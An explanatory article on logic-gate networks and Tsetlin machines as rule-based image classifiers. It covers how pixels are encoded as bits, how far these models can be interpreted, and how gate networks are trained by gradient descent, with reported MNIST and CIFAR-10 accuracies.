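# Logic-gate networks and Tsetlin machines as rule-based image classifiers

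## What rule-based image classifiers are and what is asked of them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which multiply pixel values by many learned numbers called weights and add up the results. Logic gate networks and Tsetlin machines instead turn the picture into true-or-false values, combine those values with operations such as AND and NOT, and count how many of the results favour each label. Every value before the final count is a single bit, so a person with the model can write out exactly how it got from the pixels to the answer, though this may take a long time.

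The Tsetlin machine is the older of the two. *The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) builds it from a simple learning device that M. L. Tsetlin developed in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) shows how to train a network of logic gates with the gradient methods that train neural networks.

### Gates, literals and clauses

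A Boolean variable has two possible values, true and false, or 1 and 0. Each pixel in a black-and-white image is one such variable, with, for example, 1 for black and 0 for white.

A logic gate is a function that takes two Boolean variables and returns one. Two inputs have four possible combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11), and a gate assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, OR gives 1 if at least one is, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Some of the sixteen are trivial, such as the two that always give the same value and the two that pass one input through unchanged.

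A literal is a Boolean variable or its negation, so a picture with 784 pixels supplies 1,568 literals. A clause is an AND of any number of literals. For example, "a AND NOT b" has two literals and is 1 only when a is 1 and b is 0. For an image, a clause is a partial template that requires some pixels to be black and others to be white, and leaves the rest free. Granmo shows one for the handwritten digit 1, with a column of 1s down the middle, 0s further out, and stars where either value is allowed.

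### One image, classified twice

One simple task is to tell vertical strokes from horizontal ones in a 2×2 image, with pixels a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Black pixels are 1 and white pixels are 0, so an image with a black left column and a white right column has a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0.

Three gates can do this in two layers. The first gate computes a XOR b, which is 1 because the top row has one black and one white pixel. The second computes c XOR d, which is 1 for the same reason in the bottom row. The third gate computes the AND of those two results, which is also 1, meaning "upright".

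Two clauses can also classify the same image. The clause "a AND c" is 1, so it adds a vote for "upright". The clause "a AND b" would add a vote against, but it is 0. The sum is 1 − 0 = +1. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule that, for a yes-or-no question, a sum of zero or more means yes, so the answer is again "upright".

The gates form a stack, in which later gates work on the results of earlier ones. The clauses sit side by side, each looking straight at the pixels, and meet only in the count. Running the other three possible strokes through both models shows why this matters:

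| Black pixels | a XOR b | c XOR d | Third gate (AND) | For: a AND c | Against: a AND b | Sum of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left column | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Right column | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Bottom row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gates classify all four images correctly. The clauses classify three correctly, one of them only because of the rule about ties, and misclassify the bottom row as upright. Adding two clauses fixes this, with "b AND d" voting for upright and "c AND d" voting against it. Each clause describes one pattern, so a class with several patterns needs several clauses. An XOR gate tests whether two pixels differ, regardless of which one is black, and no single clause can express that. Written as a plain OR of clauses, the three gates would need four clauses with four literals each. The difference grows quickly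 with the number of pixels, and an XOR over 16 pixels takes 15 gates or 32,768 clauses.

A clause can join forty literals in a single step, whereas two-input AND gates would need 39 gates in six layers. A clause is also easier to read, because the reader only needs to know which pixels it lists, whereas understanding the third gate in the example requires working out the first two.

### From votes to ten classes

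If each of ten classes had only one output bit, several bits could easily be 1 at once, leaving no way to choose between those classes. Petersen and colleagues therefore give each class a block of outputs. If the last layer has 1,000 gates, the first hundred belong to the first class, the next hundred to the second, and so on. The number of 1s in a block is that class's group sum, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest group sum.

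In a Tsetlin machine, each class has its own set of clauses. By default, half of them vote for the class and half vote against it. The class sum is the votes for minus the votes against, and the machine predicts the class with the highest sum. One MNIST set-up in *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026), taken from earlier Tsetlin software, has 2,000 clauses for each of the ten classes, or 20,000 in total, and each clause has 1,568 literals to choose from.

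The two families also differ in what they learn. In the 2022 gate networks, the wiring is random and fixed, and training only chooses one of the sixteen functions for each gate, using smooth approximations of the gates. In a Tsetlin machine, training chooses which literals go into each clause, using rewards and penalties to adjust a small counter for each pair of literal and clause.

### The test images, and the networks to beat

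Most of the comparisons use two collections of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28×28 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that half of the digits came from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, and that nobody's handwriting appears in both the training and the test set. They also scaled every digit to the same size and centred it, so the stroke of a 1 lands on roughly the same pixels each time, which suits a template of fixed pixels well. MNIST is an easy test, since even a plain linear classifier gets 88 percent of it right.

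CIFAR-10 is much harder. It has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32×32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the ten classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each photograph is given as 3,072 numbers, 1,024 each for red, green and blue. A cat can face either way, be any colour and appear against any background, so a single pixel's value gives very little information about the class.

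The convolutional neural network is the usual point of comparison on both collections. It uses kernels, which are small grids of weights. The network lays a kernel over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, then moves the kernel along and repeats the process. The weights stay the same at every position, so a kernel that detects a slanted edge in one corner detects it everywhere. This design also keeps the model small. For a colour image of 64×64 pixels, *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (O'Shea and Nash, 2015) counts 12,288 weights for a single neuron that takes in the whole image, against 108 for one that takes in a 6×6 patch. Pooling layers then shrink the resulting maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block. Further kernels process the smaller maps, and the last layers produce a score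 for each class. Tsetlin machines and logic-gate networks later adopted the same sliding method, using clauses and small trees of gates, respectively, in place of grids of weights.

Binary neural networks sound like the same thing as logic gate networks, and they are not. In the definition that *A Sugeno Integral View of Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2026) gives, all weights and all hidden outputs are −1 or +1. A neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and outputs +1 if the sum reaches a threshold:

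s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with output +1 if s ≥ θ and −1 otherwise.

With +1 for black and −1 for white, the image above is +1, −1, +1, −1. A neuron with those numbers as its weights gets s = 4. If one pixel flips, s falls to 2, and with θ = 2 the neuron still outputs +1, whereas a clause with the corresponding four literals would drop to 0. So the binary neuron still sums weighted evidence, usually from the entire previous layer, and the logic operations are only an efficient way to multiply. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, estimate that each multiplication and addition takes about eight gates. Those gates implement a weight with two possible values, while a single learned gate can be any of sixteen functions.

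Some Tsetlin machines also use weights. Granmo and colleagues let a clause have a whole-number weight, so that one clause can count as several votes. These weights affect only the final count, and the clause is still a plain AND.

### What the two families are for

The main papers on logic-gate networks focus on speed and size. The 2022 paper's headline result is classifying more than a million MNIST images per second on one processor core. The 2024 paper measures size in gates, because the chip area a network needs is proportional to its number of gates. Neither abstract mentions interpretability.

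Others have made the same claim of interpretability for logic-gate networks. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, Yue and Jha (2024) train the wiring as well as the gates, and present interpretability as a main benefit alongside efficiency. They tested the method on twenty classification tasks, and their best models generally have few neurons, which surely makes them easier to interpret. *Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026) calls a finished gate network "fully transparent", more or less in passing. However, Wormald, Koblah and colleagues (2025) developed a method in *eXpLogic* for explaining what such networks have learned, which suggests that the list of gates is not a sufficient explanation by itself.

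Tsetlin machines have been promoted as readable from the start. Granmo advertised "easy-to-interpret propositional formulas" and lightweight computation on bits. The 2019 convolutional version was presented as an interpretable alternative to convolutional networks that would also suit low-energy hardware. These claims have hardly changed since. Thambawita and colleagues describe a trained machine as "a readable rule set" and point to chips that recognise spoken keywords on microwatts of power.

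Their demonstration is good but limited. They trained a machine on a logic puzzle with 12 input bits and 40 percent label noise, and the program printed the rule behind the data: "IF x0 AND NOT x1 THEN 1", together with its mirror image. A photograph of a frog probably has no such two-literal rule behind it. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025), which classifies colour images, repeats that one can trace decisions through the clauses but concedes that convolutional clauses do not map directly onto the input image.

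### Three grades of inspectability

These papers use words like "transparent" to mean too many different things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers repeatedly called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished several meanings. For Boolean models, it helps to separate three meanings.

A model is *traceable* if one can follow and recompute every step from input to output exactly. It is *simulatable* if a person can work out its output by hand in reasonable time, which is Lipton's own term. And it has *meaningful parts* if its individual gates or clauses correspond to something a person can name and check, which is close to what Lipton calls decomposability. (Lipton's "algorithmic transparency" is a different matter from traceability. It concerns how well people understand the training procedure, for instance whether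 they can prove that it converges.)

Traceability is by far the weakest of these, since a computer can also log and repeat the multiplications of a convolutional network, apart from some rounding. The smallest MNIST network of Petersen and colleagues, which has 48,000 gates, is traceable because every gate is one of sixteen known functions, every wire is on record, and a computer can replay any decision bit by bit. But it is not simulatable, because a person working at one gate per second would need more than 13 hours for a single image. The largest network in the 2024 paper has 61 million gates and would take nearly two years at the same pace. There is also no reason to expect the smaller network's parts to be meaningful. A gate in its third layer depends on up to eight pixels, which the random wiring has picked from all over the image, and nobody can check a formula about eight scattered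 pixels against their idea of a 7.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) keeps Lipton's terms but treats every simulatable model as decomposable too. That seems too generous for gates, because someone can work through ten randomly wired gates on paper in a minute and still have no idea what the seventh one is for. Conversely, a machine with 20,000 clauses is far too big to run by hand, yet many of its clauses might turn out to be recognisable pieces of digits, which can only be checked by inspecting them. Lipton argued that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

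Two questions remain about both families. How close do they come to convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and does a model with many thousands of gates or clauses offer its reader anything beyond traceability? Improving accuracy is likely to make a model harder to understand, because the simplest way to improve it is to make the model bigger. In the 2022 experiments, using eight times as many gates raised MNIST accuracy by less than one percentage point, but increased the time a person would need to replay a decision by hand from 13 hours to more than four days.

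## Turning pixels into true-or-false inputs

Gates and clauses accept only true and false, but pixel values range from 0 to 255. Designers of both kinds of model therefore have to choose which yes-or-no questions to ask about each image before training. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on a framework for Tsetlin machines, points out that this choice determines how much information is kept and which clauses the machine can form. This choice can change a Tsetlin machine's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 15 percentage points.

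### One threshold for each pixel

The simplest method is to test whether each pixel exceeds a fixed threshold. On MNIST, where ink has high values, *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator* (2025) turns every pixel above 75 into 1 and the rest into 0. Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025), in *LILogic Net*, set the threshold at a quarter of full brightness, about 64. Both thresholds are well below the midpoint, so fairly faint parts of a stroke still count as ink.

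A fixed threshold works badly when part of an image is in shadow. Adaptive Gaussian thresholding gives each pixel its own threshold, T = m − C, where m is the average brightness of the surrounding block, weighted toward nearby pixels, and C is a small constant. Granmo and colleagues used this method to reduce MNIST to one bit per pixel, with a block 11 pixels wide and C = 2. Suppose a pixel of 60 has surroundings that average 40, and a pixel of 120 has surroundings that average 150. A fixed threshold of 75 turns these pixels into 0 and 1. With C = 2, the adaptive thresholds are 38 and 148, so the pixels become 1 and 0.

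The bit now means "at least nearly as bright as its surroundings", and absolute brightness is lost. In a uniform area, every pixel equals its local average and therefore passes T, so solid black and solid white patches both become all 1s.

Otsu's method sits between the two, with one threshold for the whole image, calculated from that image. It tries every possible level and keeps the one that best separates the dark pixels from the bright ones, by maximising

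p₀ · p₁ · (m₁ − m₀)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of pixels below and above the level and m₀ and m₁ are their average values. For four pixels of 10, 20, 200 and 210, a cut between 20 and 200 scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 190² = 9,025. A cut between 10 and 20 scores only about 3,333.

### What a one-bit digit loses

A one-bit MNIST image has 784 bits instead of 6,272. It loses the grey fringe along each stroke and any difference between firm and light pen marks. It keeps the shape of the stroke, which identifies the digit.

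The MNIST accuracies support this. With one bit per pixel, the convolutional Tsetlin machine of Granmo and colleagues averaged 99.33 percent, and the largest MNIST model in the 2024 paper by Petersen and colleagues reached 99.35 percent. The best network in the Granmo comparison, a combination of two large convolutional designs, reached 99.60 percent. The missing grey levels therefore account for at most this gap of about a quarter of a percentage point, and perhaps for none of it.

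Other methods depend much more on the grey levels. Granmo and colleagues quote accuracies of 99.4 percent on the original grey digits and 97.4 percent on binary ones for logistic circuits, which combine logical expressions with learned numerical weights. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, the same change lowered their accuracy from 91.3 to 87.6 percent. The one-bit digits clearly contain enough information for 99.3 percent accuracy, but not every method can reach that level with them.

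### Thermometer encoding

One bit per colour is a much harsher reduction for a photograph. Thermometer encoding keeps more by asking about several levels at once. For their smaller CIFAR-10 models in 2022, Petersen and colleagues used three thresholds, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 of full brightness. A red value of 149 is 149/255 ≈ 0.58 of the maximum:

| Question | Answer | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| Is it above 0.25? | yes | 1 |
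| Is it above 0.5? | yes | 1 |
| Is it above 0.75? | no | 0 |

The code is 110. The 1s always fill from the left, like the liquid in a thermometer, so only 000, 100, 110 and 111 can occur. Three thresholds therefore distinguish four levels, and the values 130 and 190 get the same code.

Each thermometer bit compares the pixel with one threshold, and a clause can combine two of these bits into a range. For example, "above 0.25 AND NOT above 0.75" selects the middle half of the scale. Two ordinary binary digits could also encode four levels, but they would be awkward to use in a clause. If the levels are 00, 01, 10 and 11, the last digit is 1 for the second and fourth levels, which is not a useful grouping to test for.

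*Spectral Haar Binarizer* (2026), which applies Tsetlin machines to images with many wavelength bands, contrasts thermometer encoding with one-hot encoding, where each bit marks one narrow range of values. One-hot bits suit a clause that needs exactly one of those ranges. To match a wider range, the clause must exclude each unwanted narrow range separately, whereas with thermometer bits it needs at most two literals.

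Papers differ on whether 1 or 0 means that the colour exceeds the threshold, so anyone reading published clauses has to check. Petersen and colleagues use 1, while *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites* (Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo, 2024) uses 0. The machine can express the same clauses either way, since every bit also comes negated, but a reader who assumes the wrong convention will think a clause requires a bright pixel when it requires a dark one.

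### Counting the bits

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the number of input bits is its 3,072 colour values times the number of thresholds:

| Thresholds per colour value | Levels | Input bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3,072 |
| 3 | 4 | 9,216 |
| 7 | 8 | 21,504 |
| 31 | 32 | 95,232 |

Petersen and colleagues used 31 thresholds for their larger 2022 models, and *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) uses the same number. The encoded image is nearly four times the size of the original file, which needs 24,576 bits, but it distinguishes only 32 levels of each colour instead of 256. The advantage of the longer encoding is that each bit has a simple meaning.

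Using more thresholds has improved logic gate networks only slightly. Fojcik and colleagues trained the same networks with four and with seven thresholds. The accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 model, with 256,000 gates and learned wiring, rose from 59.86 to 60.98 percent. With fixed random wiring and the same number of gates in two layers, the gain was about half as large, and a network of 8,000 randomly wired gates did not improve.

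Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-100 in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. An ordinary convolutional network improved as they added thresholds, but a convolutional logic gate network did not. They attribute this to the fixed random wiring, which connects bits regardless of whether they belong together. That seems plausible, because a gate needs two bits from the same colour value to test whether that value lies within a range. With 95,232 inputs wired at random, only about 80 of the 256,000 gates in a first layer would get such a pair.

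As a control, Petersen and colleagues also trained an ordinary fully connected network in 2022, using the same four levels per colour channel as their smaller gate networks. It had five layers and 12.6 million weights, and reached 50.79 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The smallest gate network, with 48,000 gates, did slightly better at 51.27 percent, and one with 512,000 gates reached 57.39 percent.

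The control is less useful for measuring how much coarse colour reduces accuracy, because the same network was not run on all 256 levels. The fully connected networks that the paper quotes at full colour resolution scored between 65.8 and 74.3 percent, but their training included data augmentation (extra, altered copies of the images) and in some cases guidance from a convolutional network. Four levels do not limit a classifier to 51 percent, since a convolutional gate network with the same three thresholds later reached 71.01 percent.

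### Edge maps and gradient histograms

The remaining two encodings start from the gradient, which describes how brightness changes from one pixel to the next. For each pixel, one small grid of numbers measures the left-to-right change, Gₓ, and another measures the top-to-bottom change, Gᵧ. The strength of the edge is √(Gₓ² + Gᵧ²), and its direction comes from the arctangent of Gᵧ/Gₓ.

An edge map has a 1 where there is an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Grønningsæter and colleagues apply the Canny method separately to red, green and blue. The method blurs the image slightly to suppress noise, computes the gradients, and thins each edge by keeping only the pixels where the gradient peaks. Of these, pixels above an upper threshold are edges, pixels below a lower one are not, and those in between count only if they connect to a pixel above the upper threshold.

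A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) records the strength of the edges in each direction and their approximate location. It divides the image into square cells and adds up the edge strength in each cell by direction. It then rescales the totals against a larger block of neighbouring cells, so that a dim photograph and a bright one give similar numbers. Grønningsæter and colleagues turn every number of 0.1 or more into a 1.

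*Inference Latency-Aware Tsetlin Machine Training* (2026) gives dimensions for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles. The cells are 8×8 pixels, and blocks of 24×24 pixels move across the image in steps of 8. There are four overlapping blocks of nine cells each, which makes 36 histograms. Each histogram has nine features, so the image becomes 324 features, none of which are colour values.

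### What the choice costs on CIFAR-10

Grønningsæter and colleagues trained a separate Tsetlin machine on each encoding, at sizes from 2,000 to 64,000 clauses. These are the test accuracies in percent for machines trained on the original images, without mirrored copies:

| Encoding | A bit records | 2,000 clauses | 64,000 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge map | whether the pixel is on an edge | 48.7 | 60.6 |
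| Otsu threshold | whether it is bright for this image | 56.9 | 65.0 |
| Gradient histograms | whether a cell has enough edge in one direction | 64.2 | 67.5 |
| Adaptive Gaussian | whether it is bright for its surroundings | 57.9 | 70.2 |
| Colour thermometers, 5×5 window | which side of a fixed level the colour is on | 64.5 | 75.4 |

The number of bits explains only part of this. Edge maps, Otsu thresholding and adaptive Gaussian thresholding all produce one bit per colour value, 3,072 in total, yet their accuracies at 64,000 clauses span almost ten points. Edge maps lose the most because they do not record which side of an edge is brighter.

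At 2,000 clauses, the machine has few available to learn edges itself, and the histograms do as well as the colour thermometers. With more clauses, the thermometer machine gains almost 11 points, while the histogram machine gains about 3 and stops improving at 32,000 clauses. Hand-designed features seem to help a small machine but limit a large one, since adding clauses cannot recover information that the encoding has discarded.

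Grønningsæter and colleagues also tried thermometer encodings whose thresholds follow the distribution of pixel values instead of being evenly spaced, but this did not help. The 5×5 version reached 73.3 percent, two percentage points below the evenly spaced one.

The encodings were not compared under the same settings. The edge and Otsu machines used a 10×10 window, the adaptive Gaussian machine used a 5×5 window, and the histogram machine used the whole image. These settings came from a search with 2,000 clauses, and the larger machines reused them. Among the thermometer machines, though, changing the window from 3×3 to 5×5 changed accuracy by only about one point, so the ranking is probably right, though the exact gaps may not be. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) also supports the figure for small thermometer machines, reporting 65 percent accuracy with 2,000 clauses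 per class. Combining machines with different encodings raises accuracy further.

### Are these still models of raw pixels?

Granmo and colleagues presented the convolutional Tsetlin machine as one that learns its own feature detectors rather than relying on hand-crafted ones. That is only partly true when its inputs are edge maps or gradient histograms. The larger convolutional gate networks of 2024 also rely partly on hand-crafted features, because their inputs pass through edge and curvature detectors that training doesn't change. Petersen and colleagues convert those detectors into gates and include them in the gate counts, so the size comparisons are fair. But the larger models also had more gates, finer colour and a neural network as teacher, so their results don't show how much the detectors contributed.

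Gate networks do not need such detectors. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.09 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 using thermometer bits as input. The largest 2024 network reaches 86.29 percent, but it is many times bigger.

Counting the pixels that can affect one bit is a reasonable test of how raw an input is. A thermometer bit depends on a single colour value of one pixel. A bit from the adaptive threshold for MNIST depends on up to 121 pixels, and an Otsu bit depends on every pixel in its colour channel. A histogram bit depends on an entire block of pixels, through square roots, arctangents and divisions. A computer can repeat that arithmetic, so the decision remains traceable, but not by Boolean operations alone. By this test, a machine works on raw pixels if its inputs are colour thermometers but not if they are histograms.

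Histograms and pixels are closer in readability. A literal about a histogram means more than one about a pixel. "There is a strong horizontal edge in this cell" could describe the roof of a truck, whereas "this pixel is fairly red" could describe almost anything. A person who would get nothing from five pixel literals might well understand a clause with five histogram literals.

Pixel clauses, however, are easier to check against a picture. They are also simpler than their length suggests, because a clause that requires a colour value to be above 0.25 and above 0.5 only needs the second condition. The thermometer literals in a clause therefore reduce to at most one lower and one upper limit for each colour value, and a program can paint those limits onto the image.

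Nothing similar works for a histogram bit, because many different 8×8 patches produce the same histogram, which does not record where in the cell the edge lies. Rescaling also makes the bit depend on neighbouring cells. A bold stripe in one of them raises the total for the block, which can push the value for an unchanged horizontal edge below 0.1. The clause "NOT horizontal edge here" would then be true of a cell with a clearly visible horizontal edge.

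## Training a network of logic gates by gradient descent

Once an image is a list of bits, training has to find a good function for every gate. With sixteen choices per gate, a network of 48,000 gates has 16^48,000 possible combinations, far too many to search. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent instead, which calculates how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly, then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the error. This does not work directly on logic gates, because their outputs either stay the same or jump between 0 and 1, and there is no setting halfway between an AND and an OR.

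Petersen and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 with a relaxation, a smooth version of the network used only during training. Each gate takes its two inputs from randomly chosen outputs of the previous layer. These connections stay fixed, so only the gate's function is learned.

### Smooth gates

In the relaxed network, a wire carries any number from 0 to 1, which can stand for the probability that the bit is 1. If two independent events have probabilities a and b, both happen with probability ab, so ab is the smooth version of AND. The other gates follow from the same reasoning. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 they give:

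| Gate | Smooth version | Output for a = 0.8, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a AND b | ab | 0.24 |
| a AND NOT b | a − ab | 0.56 |
| a | a | 0.80 |
| b AND NOT a | b − ab | 0.06 |
| b | b | 0.30 |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | 0.62 |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | 0.86 |

The other eight gates negate these, so each one's formula is 1 minus the corresponding formula in the table. When each input is 0 or 1, every formula gives the same answer as its logic gate.

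That leaves the choice among the sixteen gates, which is still all or nothing. Petersen and colleagues therefore give each gate sixteen parameters, w₁ to w₁₆, and convert them into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / (exp(w₁) + exp(w₂) + … + exp(w₁₆))

The output of the relaxed gate is the average of all sixteen smooth gates, weighted by these probabilities:

output = p₁f₁(a, b) + p₂f₂(a, b) + … + p₁₆f₁₆(a, b)

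Suppose that training has pushed thirteen of the probabilities to almost zero and left AND with 0.40, OR with 0.35 and XOR with 0.25. For the inputs above, the output is 0.40 × 0.24 + 0.35 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.552.

This output changes smoothly with the parameters. As wᵢ rises, the output changes at the rate pᵢ(fᵢ − output), which is +0.108 for OR and −0.125 for AND. If a higher output would help classify the image, gradient descent raises the parameter for OR and lowers the one for AND. The next batch of images may reverse these changes, but over many batches one function usually ends up with a much larger pᵢ than the others.

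### From votes to a loss, and back to real gates

The outputs of the last layer are fractions during training, so each group sum is a total of fractions. The method divides it by a constant τ, called the temperature, to get a score for each class:

score of class c = (sum of the outputs in block c) / τ

A second softmax turns the ten scores into ten probabilities. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, −ln P, where P is the probability of the correct class. The loss is 0 when P is 1 and grows without limit as P approaches 0. Its gradient passes back through the layers to all the parameters.

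After training, the network is discretized, which means each gate keeps its most probable function and drops the other fifteen. The gate in the example becomes AND, although AND has only 40 percent of the probability. Petersen and colleagues found that most gates had settled on a single function by the end of training, and that discretization changed their MNIST accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

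### The results of 2022

These are the test accuracies after discretization:

| Images | Gates | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 48,000 | 97.69 |
| MNIST | 384,000 | 98.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48,000 | 51.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512,000 | 57.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28 million | 60.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.56 million | 61.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.12 million | 62.14 |

On MNIST, the logic-gate networks did about as well as ordinary fully connected networks, which reached 97.92 percent accuracy with 118,282 weights and 98.40 percent with 22.6 million. On CIFAR-10, the last fourfold increase in gates raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Something other than size was limiting these networks, and later papers have examined the gradients, the discretization, the temperature and the wiring as possible causes.

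### Gradients that cancel

The 2022 networks have between four and eight layers, and deeper ones train badly. Rüttgers and colleagues trace this to the use of sixteen parameters per gate, one for each function, because every function appears along with its negation. In the example, raising the first input by a small amount raises AND by 0.3 times that amount and lowers NOT (a AND b) by just as much. If the two functions have similar probabilities, their effects cancel. The probabilities are random at the start of training, so much of every gate's response cancels. The gradient therefore shrinks at each layer, and in a network of 40 layers it fell to about 10⁻³⁴, too small to train anything.

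Their remedy is to use four parameters per gate, one for each row of the truth table:

output = (1 − a)(1 − b)·ω₀₀ + (1 − a)b·ω₀₁ + a(1 − b)·ω₁₀ + ab·ω₁₁

Each ω lies between 0 and 1 and is the gate's output for that pair of bits. The example gate has ω₀₀ = 0, ω₀₁ = ω₁₀ = 0.60 (from OR and XOR) and ω₁₁ = 0.75 (from AND and OR). Inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 again give 0.552, so the four ω values are a shorter description of the same relaxed gate.

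The two descriptions can produce different gates at discretization. Rounding the four numbers gives 0, 1, 1, 1, the truth table of OR. The 2022 rule picks AND, which outputs 0 for the bits 1 and 0, although the trained mixture output 0.60 for them. Rounding the rows always gives the real gate closest to the relaxed one, but choosing the most probable function can pick another gate when similar functions split the probability between them.

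Rüttgers and colleagues compared sixteen and four parameters per gate on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, using the medium 2022 design (512,000 gates in its CIFAR-10 form). With sixteen parameters, accuracy levelled off at about 28 percent even when they made the network twenty times deeper. With four, accuracy was higher at every depth, and the network passed the sixteen-parameter version's best result after 26,000 training steps instead of 222,000. The gradient still fell to 10⁻¹⁶ over 40 layers until they also started each gate as a near-copy of one input. Extra depth also eventually stopped helping, so weak gradients explain only part of the networks' difficulty with photographs.

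*Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same four-parameter formula for two-input lookup tables. With 48,000 randomly wired units, the four-parameter version reached 98.09 percent accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.92 percent for the sixteen-parameter version. Training also gradually pushes the four parameters toward 0 and 1, so the small gain may not come from the formula alone.

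### Accuracy lost at discretization

The discretization gap is the difference in accuracy between the relaxed network and the network of real gates that replaces it. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of 0.17 percentage points on MNIST and 1.31 on CIFAR-10 for networks of 384,000 gates. The gap grows with depth. In a CIFAR-10 network with twelve layers of 256,000 gates, 49.81 percent of the gates still had probabilities about as spread out as those of untrained gates. The paper calls these gates "unused", which is misleading because the finished network does use them, giving each one the function whose probability was slightly higher than the others.

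They address this by training with one function per gate at a time. Before each pass through the network, they add random noise to each gate's sixteen parameters and use only the function with the highest total. They draw the noise from a Gumbel distribution so that each function is selected with exactly its probability pᵢ. The example gate would act as AND in 40 percent of passes, OR in 35 percent and XOR in 25 percent. Picking a single function has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the gradient of the smooth mixture instead, a substitution called the straight-through estimator.

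A function that performs badly when used alone now raises the loss directly, instead of having its effect masked by averaging. The noise also steers training away from settings where a small change in the parameters, like the one discretization makes, would greatly worsen performance. Yousefi and colleagues report that the gap shrank by 98 percent, that no gates remained unsettled, and that training reached the older method's best accuracy 4.5 times sooner.

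A network can lose almost nothing at discretization and still have mediocre accuracy. The best twelve-layer network reached 57.8 percent on CIFAR-10 with about 3.1 million gates, while the 2022 network had reached 60.78 percent with 1.28 million. The comparison is a little unfair because most of the twelve-layer study's runs were limited to 48 hours.

Discretizing a network can be unsafe even when its gates look settled. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves this with a simple construction in which each of 1,000 gates has a 99 percent probability of "always 0" and a 1 percent probability of "always 1", and the ideal sum of their outputs is 10. The relaxed gates each output 0.01, so their sum is 10. Discretization turns every gate into "always 0", and the sum becomes 0. Ten gates should have become "always 1", but it is impossible to tell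 from the gates' individual probabilities which ten, or that any should.

On CIFAR-10, Gerlach switched every gate of a small convolutional network to its most probable function two-thirds of the way through training, then continued training. This raised the final accuracy from 64.63 to 66.41 percent. Switching gates one by one, based on each switch's calculated effect on the loss, gave 66.25 percent. Switching each gate only once its probabilities had settled gave 64.11 percent. Training for a while after the gates are fixed seems to matter much more than the order in which they are fixed.

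### Setting the temperature

The finished classifier omits the temperature τ, because dividing all ten group sums by the same number does not change which is highest. During training, τ controls how large a lead a class needs to get a probability near 1. Suppose two classes have group sums of 60 and 50. With τ = 1, the first class gets a probability of 0.99995. If it is the correct class, the loss is almost 0 and the image has almost no further effect on training. With τ = 10, the probability is 0.73. With τ = 100, it is 0.52, and the lead has to grow to several hundred votes before the loss becomes small.

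The best value therefore depends on how many outputs each class has. Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, trained networks with six layers of 64,000 gates on several MNIST-like collections combined. With two classes, each class has 32,000 outputs, and with 67 classes it has about 955. The accuracies in percent were:

| τ | 2 classes | 11 classes | 67 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
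| 1 | 97.92 | 91.27 | 56.78 |
| 10 | 98.96 | 96.98 | 83.42 |
| 30 | 99.17 | 97.40 | 78.40 |
| 100 | 99.27 | 96.87 | 62.12 |

With 67 classes, raising the temperature τ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy by almost 27 points without adding any gates. At the higher temperature, the logic-gate network roughly matched an ordinary fully connected network, which reached 83.53 percent on the same task.

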